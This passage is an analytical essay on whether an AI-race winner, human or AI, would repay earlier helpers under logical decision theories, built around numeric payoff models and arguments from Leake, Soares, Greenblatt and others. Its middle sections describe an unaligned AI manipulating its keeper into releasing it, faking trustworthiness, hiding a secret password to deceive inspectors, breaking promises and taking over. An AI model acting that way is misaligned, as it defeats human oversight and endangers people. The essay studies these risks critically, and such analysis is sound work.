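| **Forecast** | Whether this traveller will pay | Whether the eventual winner will pay |
| **Payment** | $1,000 | A share of the winner's resources |
| **Temptation** | Keep the money once in the city | Keep everything once in control |

The last row shows why the argument requires an updateless payer. After the win, paying only makes the winner poorer, just as it only makes the traveller poorer once he is in the city.

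But the driver can save the traveller by herself, whereas one donor or researcher barely changes the chance that AI goes well. Suppose that 20,000 people each raise someone's chance of winning by one in a million, together raising it from 10% to 12%. The winner would almost certainly have won without any particular one of them, but if he refuses to pay each of them for that reason, he pays nobody. An updateless payer avoids this mistake because he chooses one rule for all of them, based on how often he would win under it.

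The driver's prediction is also much easier. She can study the traveller's face, and he will have to pay within hours. People who want to help AI go well have to predict what someone will do years from now with more power than anyone has ever had. They have never seen anyone make that decision, so they haven't been able to test their predictions.

The helper also doesn't know who will be in a position to repay her. If the driver thinks a traveller won't pay, she can leave him in the desert. But someone who slows down AI progress gives every careful team more time, including teams that would never repay her. This reduces what each team gains from being willing to repay. Suppose that ten teams each have a 1% chance of winning, that help benefiting all of them would raise each team's chance to 1.2% if all ten would repay it, and that this increase shrinks by a tenth for each team that wouldn't.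 If one team decides to keep everything, its own chance falls only from 1.2% to 1.18%, and the other nine teams bear most of the loss.

If all ten teams decided by the same reasoning, an adopter would compare all of them repaying with none of them repaying, as an agent facing her copy would. Its own chance would be 1.2% if they all repay and 1% if none do. The case for repaying general help is therefore much stronger if the possible winners think alike. Leake gives no reason to expect that they do, and people competing to build the same technology may have very different views about decision theory.

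### What the payer can afford

Leake doesn't put numbers on any of this. The following model is only an illustration of her argument, and she did not propose it.

Suppose that the payer wins with probability w if he would keep everything, and with probability w + d if he would pay. So d is the extra chance of winning that he gets from being someone who pays. Count the whole fortune as 1 and losing as 0, and assume that his utility is linear, which means that half the fortune is half as good as all of it. If he gives away a share r when he wins, the two policies are worth:

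Keeping everything: w

Paying: (w + d) × (1 − r)

Paying is the better policy when

(w + d) × (1 − r) > w

r < d / (w + d)

The right-hand side is the fraction of his wins that result from the policy. Among a thousand people in his position, with w at 10% and d at 2 percentage points, 100 win if none of them would pay, and 120 win if all of them would. Each winner gets one fortune, so those who would pay can give away up to 20 of their 120 fortunes, or one sixth, and still have at least as many as if none of them would pay.

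With w fixed at 0.10, the limit depends on d as follows:

| d | Chance of winning if he would pay | Largest share worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12% | 16.7% |
| 0.0001 | 10.01% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% |

In the first row, a policy of paying a tenth is worth 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108, which is better than 0.10, but a policy of paying a fifth is worth only 0.096. In the second row, even paying a tenth would cost him almost a tenth of his expected fortune and gain him almost nothing. In the third row, any payment is a pure loss, so an adopter keeps everything, as a CDT agent would.

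The same formula gives the highest price that Parfit's traveller should be willing to pay. If the driver is right 70% of the time, w is 0.3 and d is 0.4, so the traveller should pay at most four sevenths of what his life is worth to him. This matches the limit of about $571,000 we found earlier.

Most of the help that a winner received might not count towards d. Suppose that help tripled his chance of winning, from 4% to 12%, but three quarters of that increase came from people who would have helped anyway because they feared for their own lives. Without the policy of paying, his chance would still have been 10%. The policy added only 2 of the 12 percentage points, so he should give away no more than a sixth of his fortune.

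Whether the winner has reason to repay helpers depends on their sensitivity, meaning how much their decision to help was affected by whether he would in fact pay. People who helped in the hope of a reward do not necessarily qualify. If they would have been just as hopeful about a winner who was going to keep everything, he gained nothing from being willing to pay them.

If the payer can't tell afterwards which helpers were sensitive, he has to divide the same total among all of them. If three quarters of the help would have come anyway and he pays for all help at the same rate, only a quarter of the money goes to people who helped because of his policy. Each of them gets a quarter of what he could have offered had he known who they were.

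The limit also depends on what the payer wants. Someone with an enormous fortune may hardly notice the loss of part of it. If four times the resources are only twice as good for him, the limit in the first row rises from 16.7% to 1 − (0.10/0.12)², or about 31%. On the other hand, losing may not be so bad. Many people who work on AI safety would be quite happy if another careful team succeeded instead. If losing is worth L to the payer, where winning and keeping everything is worth 1, the limit falls to

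d × (1 − L) / (w + d)

This is 8.3% when losing is half as good as winning. A winner who would have been just as happy for someone like him to win has no reason to repay help that only affected which of them won, though he may still have reason to repay help that made it more likely that any of them would win.

### What the helper needs

A self-interested helper has her own condition. Suppose that helping costs her c, that she would get a reward R if the payer won and paid, and that she thinks he would pay with probability q if he won. Helping is worthwhile when

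q × (w + d) × R > c

If she gives up $50,000 for someone with a 12% chance of winning, and thinks he would be equally likely to pay or keep everything, she needs a reward of more than $50,000 / 0.06, or about $833,000. The reward has to be about seventeen times her cost to make up for the risk that he loses or doesn't pay.

R includes only what she gets because she helped. Leake hopes that a good AI would give everyone a fair share of the future, regardless of how much leverage they happened to have. If so, a helper would get that share even if she had done nothing, so her reward would have to be in addition to it. A person who already has a long, comfortable life may not want much more, which would make it hard to offer her anything worth $833,000 to her today.

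We can now ask when both sides gain. Suppose there are N such helpers and the fortune is worth F. The helpers need at least N × c / (q × (w + d)) between them, and the payer can afford at most F × d / (w + d). There is room for a bargain only if

N × c < q × d × F

If the helpers were sure that he would pay, q would be 1, and the help would only have to cost less than it adds to his expected fortune. Their doubts make the condition harder to meet. Suppose a thousand helpers each give up $50,000, or $50 million in total. If the fortune is $10 billion, d is 0.02 and q is one half, the right-hand side is $100 million. The helpers need at least 8.3% of the fortune, and the payer gains if he gives less than 16.7%, so any share in between leaves both sides better off. If the helpers put the chance that he would pay at only 20%, the right-hand side is $40 million and no bargain is possible, even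 if he would certainly have paid.

The model doesn't determine where between 8.3% and 16.7% the payment should be. This is the bargaining problem that Barasz and colleagues left unsolved for programs like FairBot. It is harder for people who can't talk to each other, because the helper has to guess both whether the payer would pay and what amount the payer would consider fair.

Many real helpers would need much less, because they care whether AI goes well. Someone who believes that she and her children will die if AI goes badly has a strong reason to help even if nobody ever repays her. But the stronger this reason is, the more likely she is to help anyway, and the less a selfish payer gains from being willing to repay her.

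### Objections from other commenters

In the comments on Eden and Mowshowitz, one person replied to Leake, "That's not how LDT works". When another commenter said that her claim didn't seem clearly ruled out, a critic explained that LDT doesn't oblige people to compensate you just because you had the theory in mind when you did them a favour. To cooperate with someone in a prisoner's dilemma, you need information about how they will choose, and Leake doesn't know who or what will control the future.

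Leake answered that if you expect someone to follow LDT reliably, and you actually help them to make AI safe, you can expect a reward, because agents who give such rewards succeed more often. She said she wasn't talking about favours in general.

The critic then compared adopters to PrudentBot, the program that cooperates with conditional cooperators but exploits programs that cooperate with everybody. Such an agent rewards a helper only if she would have withheld her help from an agent that wasn't going to repay her. To make her help conditional in this way, she would have to analyse the AI's code, which is far beyond what anyone can do now.

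The theory doesn't require that much. The driver in Parfit's story can't read the traveller's source code, and the traveller should be willing to pay $1,000 even if the driver's guesses are only slightly better than chance. People can learn something about how someone will behave from what that person has done and written. But the critic is right that the help has to depend somehow on what the payer would do, because otherwise d is 0.

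Leake replied that a helper can do things that help whoever wins, and so earn a share from them, without knowing who that will be. The critic objected that her decision to help would then be independent of whether that particular winner would pay her. Leake answered that the helper can have some confidence, without being certain, that someone will pay, and can take this into account when she decides how much to help.

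That is a good answer to whether she should help, but it doesn't show that the winner should pay. Suppose she thinks that 30% of the people who might end up in control would repay her, but she can't tell which ones. If the reward is large enough, she has good reason to help. But a winner who would repay her has received no more help than he would have if he were one of the other 70%. His willingness to pay gained him nothing, so if he considers only his own policy, he should keep everything. Once she realises this, she should lower her estimate to exclude selfish winners who reason this way, and count only people who would pay for some other reason.

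One defence of Leake doesn't require the helper to tell possible winners apart. Perhaps all adopters reason alike about repayment, and the helper can work out roughly what they will conclude. If they had concluded that they should keep everything, she would have noticed, and her estimate would have been lower than 30%. An adopter who wins can then regard himself as choosing for all the others, as an FDT agent does when she plays against a copy. But this defence assumes that people today can follow the reasoning of a future adopter, perhaps a far more intelligent one, well enough for their estimate to depend on what that adopter concludes.

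The critic finally conceded that some winners might pay, but said they would do so because they value reciprocity, not because such a trade would maximise their utility. Leake asked whether the critic also thought that people who don't value reciprocity for its own sake could never get a lift in Parfit's hitchhiker, or would always take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Even if Yudkowsky, for example, cared nothing for reciprocity, she would expect him to pay the driver, take one box, and reward the people who had helped if he came to control the future.

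Yudkowsky is the most favorable case for the helper, because he has defended one-boxing in print for many years. His writing would give her evidence of how he reasons, and if he had reasoned differently, he would presumably have written something else. Her forecast would therefore have some connection to the decision procedure he would use later. But anyone can write that a winner should repay earlier helpers, and it is hard to tell from an essay whether its author would give up a sixth of everything he controlled to do so. Most people with a serious chance of controlling advanced AI have published nothing on the subject.

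The disagreement over motives is hard to settle by observation, since a grateful winner and a selfish adopter might both send the same payment. But the grateful winner would probably also want to reward people who would have helped regardless of repayment, while the selfish adopter would keep the money if he could tell who they were.

### How much would a surviving civilisation pay?

Oliver Habryka and Thomas Kwa discussed the same idea, but with a whole civilisation repaying its earlier helpers. The discussion began with the questions of how to plan responsibly for retirement if AGI might end existing property rights, and whether people should try to leave a clear record of the good they had done. Habryka guessed that if things go well, many people will want to reward those who helped. He expected to spend many of his own resources on giving past people incentives to do good. He saw little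 need for helpers to keep records, because a superintelligent civilisation should be very good at working out what each of them did and whether it helped.

Kwa was pessimistic, partly because people have seldom received large material rewards for good they had already done. He also pointed out that most people don't accept a decision theory in which a reward given after a one-time act can be an incentive to do it. For such an incentive to work, he argued, both sides have to believe in it the way they believe in property rights.

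He wanted to hear somebody with real power name a rate. It would reassure him if an AI company, a state or anyone else likely to have substantial control over the future had even mentioned paying at least 10⁻⁸ of all the resources that civilisation can ever reach for each "microdoom" averted. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Bringing the risk down from certainty to zero would avert a million of them, so the most that a civilisation could owe at this rate is

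1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01, or 1% of its resources

If people had reduced the risk from 40% to 10%, they would have averted 300,000 microdooms, and the repayment would be 0.3%.

This would be a very large reward for an individual. If there are ten billion galaxies within reach, someone who averted a single microdoom would receive a hundred of them. Yet it would be a small sacrifice for the civilisation. In the model above, with survival counted as winning, giving away 1% is worthwhile as long as the civilisation's willingness to reward helpers accounts for more than 1% of its chance of surviving. If that chance were 60%, the policy would have to account for more than 0.6 percentage points of it. Kwa worried that too few people would believe in the bargain for it to have even this much effect.

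Habryka disagreed with him about how people behave. He said that societies routinely give prizes for past achievements, and that an employer who refused to reward good work because it was a one-time thing would seem mildly sociopathic. He admitted that people are rewarded with money less often than with status. Others replied that employers have reputations to protect, so their decisions are not really one-time, and that employers do not go back and reward people who have already left. One participant offered to sell shares in any future prizes to anyone who expected the prizes to be worth at least 1% of the work's impact, but doubted the sale would go through because people have such valuable uses for money now.

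Habryka also pointed to games with a known last round. If people thought it rational to defect in a single encounter, they would defect in the last round, when there is no future cooperation left to protect. Knowing this, they would also defect in the round before it, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. People don't play like this. One reply was that people have learned not to cheat in the last round because being trustworthy is useful. It doesn't follow that they will do whatever a rough human version of LDT seems to recommend when that recommendation depends on their own guesses about whose decisions are linked to whose.

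Habryka was optimistic mainly because he regards the arguments about decision theory as true in the same boring way as facts about the physical world. He thought future people were about as likely to get decision theory wrong as to stop believing in evolution. Another commenter found this far too confident, because FDT and updateless decision theory may be mistaken and intelligent people are not always good at philosophy. The commenter added that we have little idea what these theories imply about dealings between a human and a superintelligence, because nobody has stated them precisely enough to do the calculation. Habryka replied that if our theories are wrong, we should expect much more intelligent people to find better ones. He agreed that he didn't know how to do the calculation, but was still confident that any theory that rules out such incentives altogether is false.

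The commenter then said that even if CDT is false, the correct theory might still imply that rewards given after the event provide practically no incentive to people alive today. In the model, d would be close to zero. A civilisation could then understand decision theory perfectly and still not reward its helpers, because they had been unable to work out what it would do.

Habryka accepted that this was possible but thought it pretty unlikely. Overall, he estimated that if humanity comes through the arrival of superintelligence well, there is about a 70% chance that future civilisations will spend a decent amount of resources on rewarding past conduct.

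Habryka's estimate is a considered guess, and it doesn't give the rate that Kwa asked for. It is also only partly a prediction about decision theory. He expects many people to share his wish to reward those who helped. If they pay for that reason, his forecast could come true even if Leake is wrong about what a selfish winner would do.

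## Whether a helper can tell who will pay

A selfish winner gains from being willing to repay helpers only if some of them would otherwise have withheld their help. Nate Soares, co-author of the paper that introduced FDT, thinks people who learn about logical decision theories often forget this and conclude that agents who follow these theories are friendly to one another. He was responding to ideas like Will Eden's suggestion that an AI that doesn't care about humans might still leave them a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

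Soares answers that adopters cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. Likewise, they take one box in Newcomb's problem only if its contents depend on their decision.

### A rock marked "cooperate"

Soares imagines an adopter who plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a rock marked "cooperate". The rock cooperates whatever she does, so she defects, as PrudentBot does against CooperateBot. Similarly, a selfish recipient would not repay a helper who would have helped anybody, because the help did not depend on repayment.

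Soares allows one exception. Suppose that 10% of the opponents an agent might face are rocks, and that the other 90% cooperate only with agents who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the standard payoffs, her two policies are worth:

Cooperating with everyone: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1

Defecting only against rocks: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2

She should therefore cooperate with the rocks. With these payoffs, this holds as long as more than half of her possible opponents judge her in this way and can find out how she treats rocks. A commenter pointed out that players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma don't have this information.

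Soares doubts that the exception would protect humanity from an indifferent AI. The judges' influence depends on how much they have to offer, not on how many there are. If an AI could gain half of the reachable universe by exploiting people, alien civilisations would have to offer it more than that to dissuade it. He also doubts that many of these civilisations would object to its exploiting rocks.

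The exception is easier to imagine among people. The payer in the opening story might need many helpers, one of whom trusts everybody. If most of the others can foresee whether he would cheat her, and would refuse to help him if he would, he should pay her too, but only because he values their help.

### Releasing a machine that wants only paperclips

Soares's main example is a person who has locked up a machine whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips. If she never releases it, it gets nothing. If she releases it, it will take over the reachable universe, and she hopes it will give her half in return. Soares doubts that it would come to a bargain. He expects the machine would manipulate her into releasing it, or a bureaucracy would release it because a competitor was close behind. But he sets these doubts aside to see whether the bargain would work.

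She studies the machine and doesn't fully understand it, but it seems to reason like an adopter. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it would give her half the universe, so releasing it is worth a quarter of the universe on average. This seems better than waiting for somebody else's AI, so she lets it out.

Once the machine controls everything, it considers whether she would still have released it if it had been going to betray her. She would have, because it would have looked the same to her and she would have made the same guess.

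| How she decides | Share kept by a machine that pays half | Share kept by a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Releases it on a guess | 1/2 | 1 |
| Releases it only if she can see that it will pay | 1/2 | 0 |

If the helper is only guessing whether the machine will repay her, the machine gives up half the universe by repaying her and gains nothing. An updateless machine would also keep everything, because that was already the better policy before she released it. Her guess of 50% was far too high, since she could have worked out that a machine in this position would keep everything. If she can see what the machine will do, it can get out only if it will repay her.

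The paperclip machine has a reason to pay only if the people inspecting it can tell what this particular machine will do, and would keep it locked up if it were going to betray them. Soares agrees that people must be at least slightly more likely to release a friendly AI than a hostile one, but thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the machine can't turn itself into a friendly AI by paying.

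### The incentive to look trustworthy

A machine that would repay its helper has good reason to make its mind easy to read, but one that wouldn't has good reason to seem just as readable. Soares thinks the incentive to deceive is stronger, because a successful deceiver keeps everything. If the helper doesn't understand some parts of the machine, a deceptive machine can give her any reassurance that an honest one could.

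The machine could also be honest with only some partners. Soares imagines that it hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that people can't understand. The machine cooperates with an alien superintelligence that inspects it and finds the password, but betrays people, who don't find it. Soares isn't sure how much the machine should hide, because too much complexity might put off partners who could otherwise have understood it.

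*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares such a machine to a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. She should buy the car if she is more than 80% sure it works. But if the salesman can see that she knows nothing about cars, he will offer her a broken one however sure she is, so her only remedy is to learn to tell working cars from broken ones.

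A sincere promise would not solve the problem either. In another example from the article, an AI company has two months before a reckless rival builds an AI that would kill everyone and destroy the company's own AI. The company's AI badly wants a deal. Even if it could bind itself, people couldn't distinguish a binding promise from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI will decide once it is far more intelligent. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. The AI could offer people tools for examining its mind, but they would need a way to check the tools.

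Parfit's driver can more easily tell whether the traveller will pay, because the traveller who promises to pay in the desert will be much the same person when he reaches the city a few hours later.

### Whether people who could check the bargain would need it

Soares suspects that anyone who could read an alien mind well enough to make this bargain could also build an AI that is good to people without such a bargain. They would have to find the promise in the machine's mind, make sure that no other part could override it, and check what the machine was promising. If they wanted half the universe turned into diamonds, they would need to know that the machine's concept of a diamond matched theirs, and "a good future" is much harder to specify than "diamonds".

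Some commenters found this too pessimistic. One suggested that checking whether a program is safe might be easier than writing a safe program. Another thought the machine could promise to learn human concepts later, because getting an AI to care about what people want is harder than getting it to understand them. This would make the promise easier to state, but people would still have to verify that the machine would keep it.

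If checking an AI is easier than building one, people could demand much more than half. In Soares's proposal, they keep the machine switched off unless it writes the code for a new AI that they can verify would use 99.9% of the universe as humanity would want on reflection, and 0.1% for paperclips. If the machine refuses, they try a different one. This is still a bargain, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that people who can verify bargains don't need them. But they would only have to check the new AI's code, not rely on the original machine's gratitude or honesty.

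This part of Soares's argument doesn't apply to human payers, because someone who can recognise an honest person can't thereby create one and put them in power.

### When the helper can partly tell

So far, the person has been able either to read the machine perfectly or not at all. Suppose instead that she would release it with probability a if it were going to pay, and with probability b if it were not. Paying her a share r is the better policy when

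a × (1 − r) > b

r < 1 − b/a

This is the payer's inequality from the previous section, with b as his chance of winning if he would keep everything and a as his chance if he would pay. Giving up half is worthwhile for the machine only if the helper is more than twice as likely to release it if it would pay. If a is 90% and b is 81%, the machine gains only if it gives up less than a tenth. A helper who can only partly tell who will pay may therefore still give the machine reason to pay a small share, so an argument that it won't give away half doesn't show that it won't give away a twentieth.

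However, the machine may later discover how she made her decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she understands the machine and releases it only if it will pay her. Otherwise she is guessing and releases it anyway. If the machine pays her a tenth of the universe in both cases, it keeps 90%. If it pays her only when she understood it, it keeps 99% on average, because she still releases it in both cases.

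An updateless machine can follow this policy, just as an updateless diner can decide in advance to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Soares expects a superintelligence to be able to distinguish people who understood it from people who guessed, since people who look in the wrong place leave evidence of it. Those who guessed would then get nothing, even if the machine had good reason to pay the few who understood.

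How much insight a helper needs may also depend on the machine. One commenter imagined an AI that treats its choice as linked to that of anyone who reasons even roughly as it does, and another that sees a link only with near-perfect simulations of itself. FDT has no general account of subjunctive dependence, so it is hard to say which of them would be right.

Another commenter hoped that an AI might be updateless enough to choose its policy as if it didn't know which agent it would be. It might then be generous to people because it could have been one of them, whether or not they could predict it. But as someone replied, an AI that already knows its goals has no obvious incentive to set that knowledge aside. The traveller in the desert, by contrast, had a reason to adopt a policy of paying even though he already knew who he was and what he wanted.

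### Asking for a billionth instead of half

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts several of Soares's points but thinks they don't address the main question. He claims that an AI that doesn't share human goals is still fairly likely to spend a tiny fraction of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what existing people want. Much of Soares's argument is about a vastly larger share, half the universe.

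Under the inequality above, the machine gives away half only if its willingness to give accounts for more than half of its chance of release, but to give away a billionth, that willingness has to account for just over a billionth of the chance.

Soares considers an even smaller request, for a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. He thinks a superintelligence could still refuse the person, because it could be sure enough that her decision didn't depend on its conduct. He compares the evidence needed to about 75 coin tosses, though 10⁻²⁴ corresponds more closely to 80. An AI that could devote a star's worth of resources to studying human beings might well gather that much evidence. But he admits that small gifts are easier to get than large ones, and that his numbers could be wrong.

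Relying on a probability of 10⁻²⁴ would be rash in an argument this speculative. If people have only a tiny amount of insight into which machines will pay, that may not justify even a tiny payment. If traitors put more effort into looking trustworthy than honest machines do, people might be slightly more likely to release a traitor. In that case b is larger than a, and the machine loses by being willing to pay anything.

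Greenblatt's case mostly rests on other motives. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. He gives about an 85% chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motive to do this, and about a 70% chance that it would have a strong enough one. The AI might care slightly about people, or somebody else might compensate it for sparing them. Even so, he expects about half of all people to die if such an AI takes over, partly because killing them might help it win. One reader put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%.

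An AI doesn't have a reason to spare people just because it would give up little by doing so, as Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he doesn't send people $77 just because he would hardly miss it. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), grants that Soares refutes the weaker proposals for trading with an AI for mercy, but defends one that uses simulations.

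Greenblatt gives a serious reason to doubt that an AI takeover would kill everyone. But an AI that spared people because it cared about them, or because someone else gave it something in return, would presumably also spare those who had tried to keep it locked up, so it would not be repaying anyone for releasing it.

### Whether people and a future AI are in a prisoner's dilemma

Soares's view seems to conflict with what Yudkowsky wrote some fifteen years earlier. Wei Dai, whose post founded updateless decision theory, had supposed that clever players would defect in any round they knew would stay private. Yudkowsky replied that they would cooperate even then, because simpler players could predict the clever players' policy and would respond to it. If a simpler player wrongly expected them to defect, he considered the mistake hers.

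On Dai's reading, this implies that people could cooperate with an adopter in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma as long as they didn't wrongly expect it to defect. For AI, it would mean that if nobody can make a superintelligence share human goals, people should "cooperate" by building one anyway, and it should "cooperate" by treating them well. Dai had argued against Yudkowsky's position at the time. He brought it up again because he thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the confusion Soares was trying to clear up.

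Yudkowsky answered that he had used "simpler players" to mean players that could simulate their opponents faithfully but couldn't work out which rounds were private. He apologised for not realising that they were discussing humans. Dai then quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky had discussed how Dai was predicting a clever player, which supports Dai's memory of the conversation. But Yudkowsky had also warned in that comment that people would lose out if clever players worked out that those people's actions didn't really depend on what the clever players would do. So he had already stated the condition on which Soares's argument depends.

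Another commenter denied that people and a future AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, because people can't make their choice depend on what the AI will do. Dai replied that the definition doesn't require this. In the original story, each prisoner acts without seeing what the other does. Yudkowsky added the idea that players could still respond to each other's choices by simulating or reasoning about them. The commenter answered that players normally at least know who they are playing against, and that nobody could coordinate with a mind picked at random.

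Dai is right about the definition, since a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. But whether the AI has a reason to repay people doesn't depend on what the game is called. If people would build it no matter what it was going to do, it can treat them like the rock. Parfit's hitchhiker is a closer comparison, because people have to act first and the AI decides later, when it no longer needs them.

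### Unfamiliar minds and people with a record

Soares's argument is about a mind that nobody understands, but the payer in Leake's argument could be a human, such as the founder of an AI company. Helpers know much more about people. They share most of the payer's emotions, they can ask others who have dealt with him, and he can't redesign his own mind to contain a secret password.

People also keep promises for reasons unrelated to decision theory. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, evolution probably gave them a general dislike of cheating because this was easier to produce than an accurate sense of when cheating is safe. A helper may therefore be right to expect an honourable person who has never heard of FDT to repay them. An AI probably won't have the same dislike of cheating, because it comes about in a different way.

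The article also warns about honour between people of very unequal power. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In the eighteenth century the East India Company backed Mir Jafar, a military commander, to become ruler of Bengal, and soon afterwards it effectively ruled Bengal itself. But other rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters. Because people differ so much, helpers can try to judge who will repay them, but they usually have to do so before they can see how the person behaves when he no longer needs anyone.

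The payer's inequality shows how accurately helpers must judge who will pay. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of winning without help and a 15% chance with it. The table shows how much he can afford to pay, depending on how well helpers can tell whether he would.

| Chance that they help him if he would pay | Chance that they help him if he would not | Largest share worth paying |
|---|---|---|
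| 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 70% | 0% |

In the second row, for example, he wins 14.5% of the time if he would pay and 11% of the time if he would not, so 3.5 of the 14.5 percentage points are due to his willingness to pay. Even the modest judgement in the third row supports a payment of up to 4%, which could be an enormous sum. A human payer would also usually find it hard to tell afterwards which helpers had judged him well, so he would have to spread the money among all of them. This difficulty might disappear if he controlled a superintelligence that could investigate them.

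Someone who plans to keep a vast fortune rather than repay his helpers can still repay every small debt along the way, so a record of small repayments is weak evidence that he will repay them. An occasion when he could have secretly kept a large sum but didn't is much stronger evidence. If the helpers trust him only because most people in his profession are honest, they would have trusted him just as much if he had been a cheat. Their trust then gives him no more reason to pay than a Scot has to take one box when MacAskill's predictor goes only by nationality.

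Dai doubts that logical decision theory makes much difference in dealings between human beings. He guesses that people vary so much in their attitudes to risk, their ethical views and their opinions of one another that hardly any of their decisions are linked, so following the theory would lead them to much the same choices as following CDT. If he is right, one defence of Leake's argument fails for humans, because a human winner can't regard himself as choosing for every other adopter. But a helper doesn't need to resemble the payer to predict him, just as the driver doesn't need to resemble the traveller.

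Soares's objection is therefore weakest when a helper knows a particular candidate well and would refuse to help him if she thought he would keep everything. It still applies in full to someone who slows down AI progress for the benefit of whoever wins. If the candidate she trusts plans to let an AI decide how to use his fortune, she also has to predict what the AI will do.

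## Agents who do not accept the theory

A helper who knows a candidate well may discover that the candidate follows CDT. If he wins, he will keep his whole fortune, because giving some of it away would gain him nothing. By his own standards this is not a mistake, and nobody will be powerful enough to punish him.

While he was poor, a CDT payer would gladly have bound himself to pay later. If he had, he would now spend part of his fortune on getting free. Arbital describes a similar case. A CDT agent who expects a visit from Newcomb's predictor might pay an assistant $100 to stand beside her with a gun and threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the predictor has gone, she would pay another $100 to make the assistant leave.

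### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

An AI might be able to rewrite its own decision procedure, so it might not need a gunman. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what a CDT agent would turn itself into. Suppose somebody is about to copy the agent, and the two copies will then play a prisoner's dilemma. If the agent first turns itself into one that cooperates with its copy, both copies will cooperate, so it makes the change. But if it gets the chance only after the copying, it refuses, even though it wants the same things as before, because changing itself would have no effect on the other copy.

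In Arbital's version, a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. From then on, it takes one box if the predictor examined it after 7am and both boxes if she examined it earlier, even if her forecasts are equally accurate in both cases. Logical decision theorists call the new agent "Son-of-CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents it later creates will have the same 7am cut-off.

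The cut-off depends on where the predictor's information came from, not on when she uses it. She might examine the agent at 6am and work out at 9am what it must have become. It will still take both boxes, because nothing it did at 7am could affect what she saw at 6am. A payer who rewrites himself in this way would treat his helpers as follows:

| What the helper's forecast relies on | When she helps | Does he have reason to repay her? |
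|---|---|---|
| What he was like before the change | Before the change | No |
| What he was like before the change | After the change | No |
| What he is like after the change | After the change | Yes, if she would otherwise have refused to help |

One commenter doubted that a CDT agent would settle for this, and asked why an agent that wants paperclips wouldn't hand control to a full LDT agent, which would do better even when the forecast came before the handover. But the CDT agent uses CDT to judge the handover too. It takes the earlier forecasts as fixed, so a successor that honoured them would seem to be giving up paperclips for nothing. The commenter accepted having assumed that the handover would make the predictor revise her forecast.

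The cut-off can be expensive. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher has an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost her and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays her $100 million. She will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows this, and can rewrite itself before she decides. It would do best if it were an agent that refuses to pay. But her forecast relies on the old code, so the AI thinks that rewriting itself won't change what she does. It also thinks that if she releases the virus, refusing will cost it an extra $50 million, so it might pay up to $49 million to avoid an update that would make it refuse. She foresees this and releases the virus.

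Early helpers are in a similar position to this researcher, except that they offer help instead of making a threat. They know the AI only as it was before it changed, so it has no reason to repay them afterwards. If they can foresee this and want to be repaid, they won't help.

### If nobody knew the earlier self well

One could reply that the cut-off hardly matters in practice. The researcher needs the source code and must be able to predict the AI's behaviour from it. Almost no one is likely to have modelled an AI in such detail before it could rewrite itself, so the AI would have few early forecasts to ignore and would lose little by ignoring them.

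This may well be right, but it weakens the case for repaying early helpers by just as much. If nobody could tell from the early version what the later version would do, then nobody's decision to help depended on whether the later version would repay them, so even an agent that fully accepts the theory would have no reason to do so.

Suppose that an AI can't succeed without its early helpers, and that they have a 51% chance of helping it if it would repay them and a 50% chance if it wouldn't. An adopter could give them at most 1 − 50/51, or about 2%, of what it gains without doing worse on average than an AI that wouldn't repay them. Son-of-CDT would give them nothing, but they would lose little by this. If the two chances were 90% and 45%, an adopter could give them up to half. So the choice between the two theories makes a large difference to early helpers only if they were good judges of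 what the AI would become.

### Helpers who are not thinking about repayment

A helper does not have to accept FDT. Parfit's driver is merely selfish and good at reading people. If a CDT helper thinks that the payer will reward everyone who helped, she has an ordinary causal reason to help. But if she also thinks that every rational person follows CDT, she will expect no reward, though most people have never considered which decision theory rational people follow.

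Suppose that a thousand people each give up $50,000, raising a payer's chance of winning $10 billion from 10% to 12%. Ten of them helped only because they correctly predicted that he would pay, and the other 990 would have helped anyway. His willingness to pay then added only 0.02 percentage points to his chance of winning, so he can afford to give away at most 0.17% of the fortune, or about $16.7 million. If he can identify the ten, he can pay them $1.67 million each. If he has to pay all thousand equally, they get $16,700 each. Since he had only a 12% chance of winning, each of the ten needed a payment of at least $417,000 to make helping worthwhile, so a deal can benefit both him and the ten only if he can tell them apart from the rest.

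Yudkowsky is doubtful about reciprocity for similar reasons. He thinks it makes strategic sense only for LDT agents, and only towards those who can predict them well enough and have some negotiating power.

One commenter objected that reciprocity can also make sense in repeated play. Suppose a CDT agent plays many rounds against a simple program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The agent benefits from cooperating, even though it doesn't follow LDT and the program doesn't predict anything. Another commenter replied that the ability to affect future rounds is a kind of negotiating power. That seems right, but it satisfies only the last of Yudkowsky's three conditions, and he appeared to require all of them. So the objection holds against his statement as worded, but not if he meant only single encounters.

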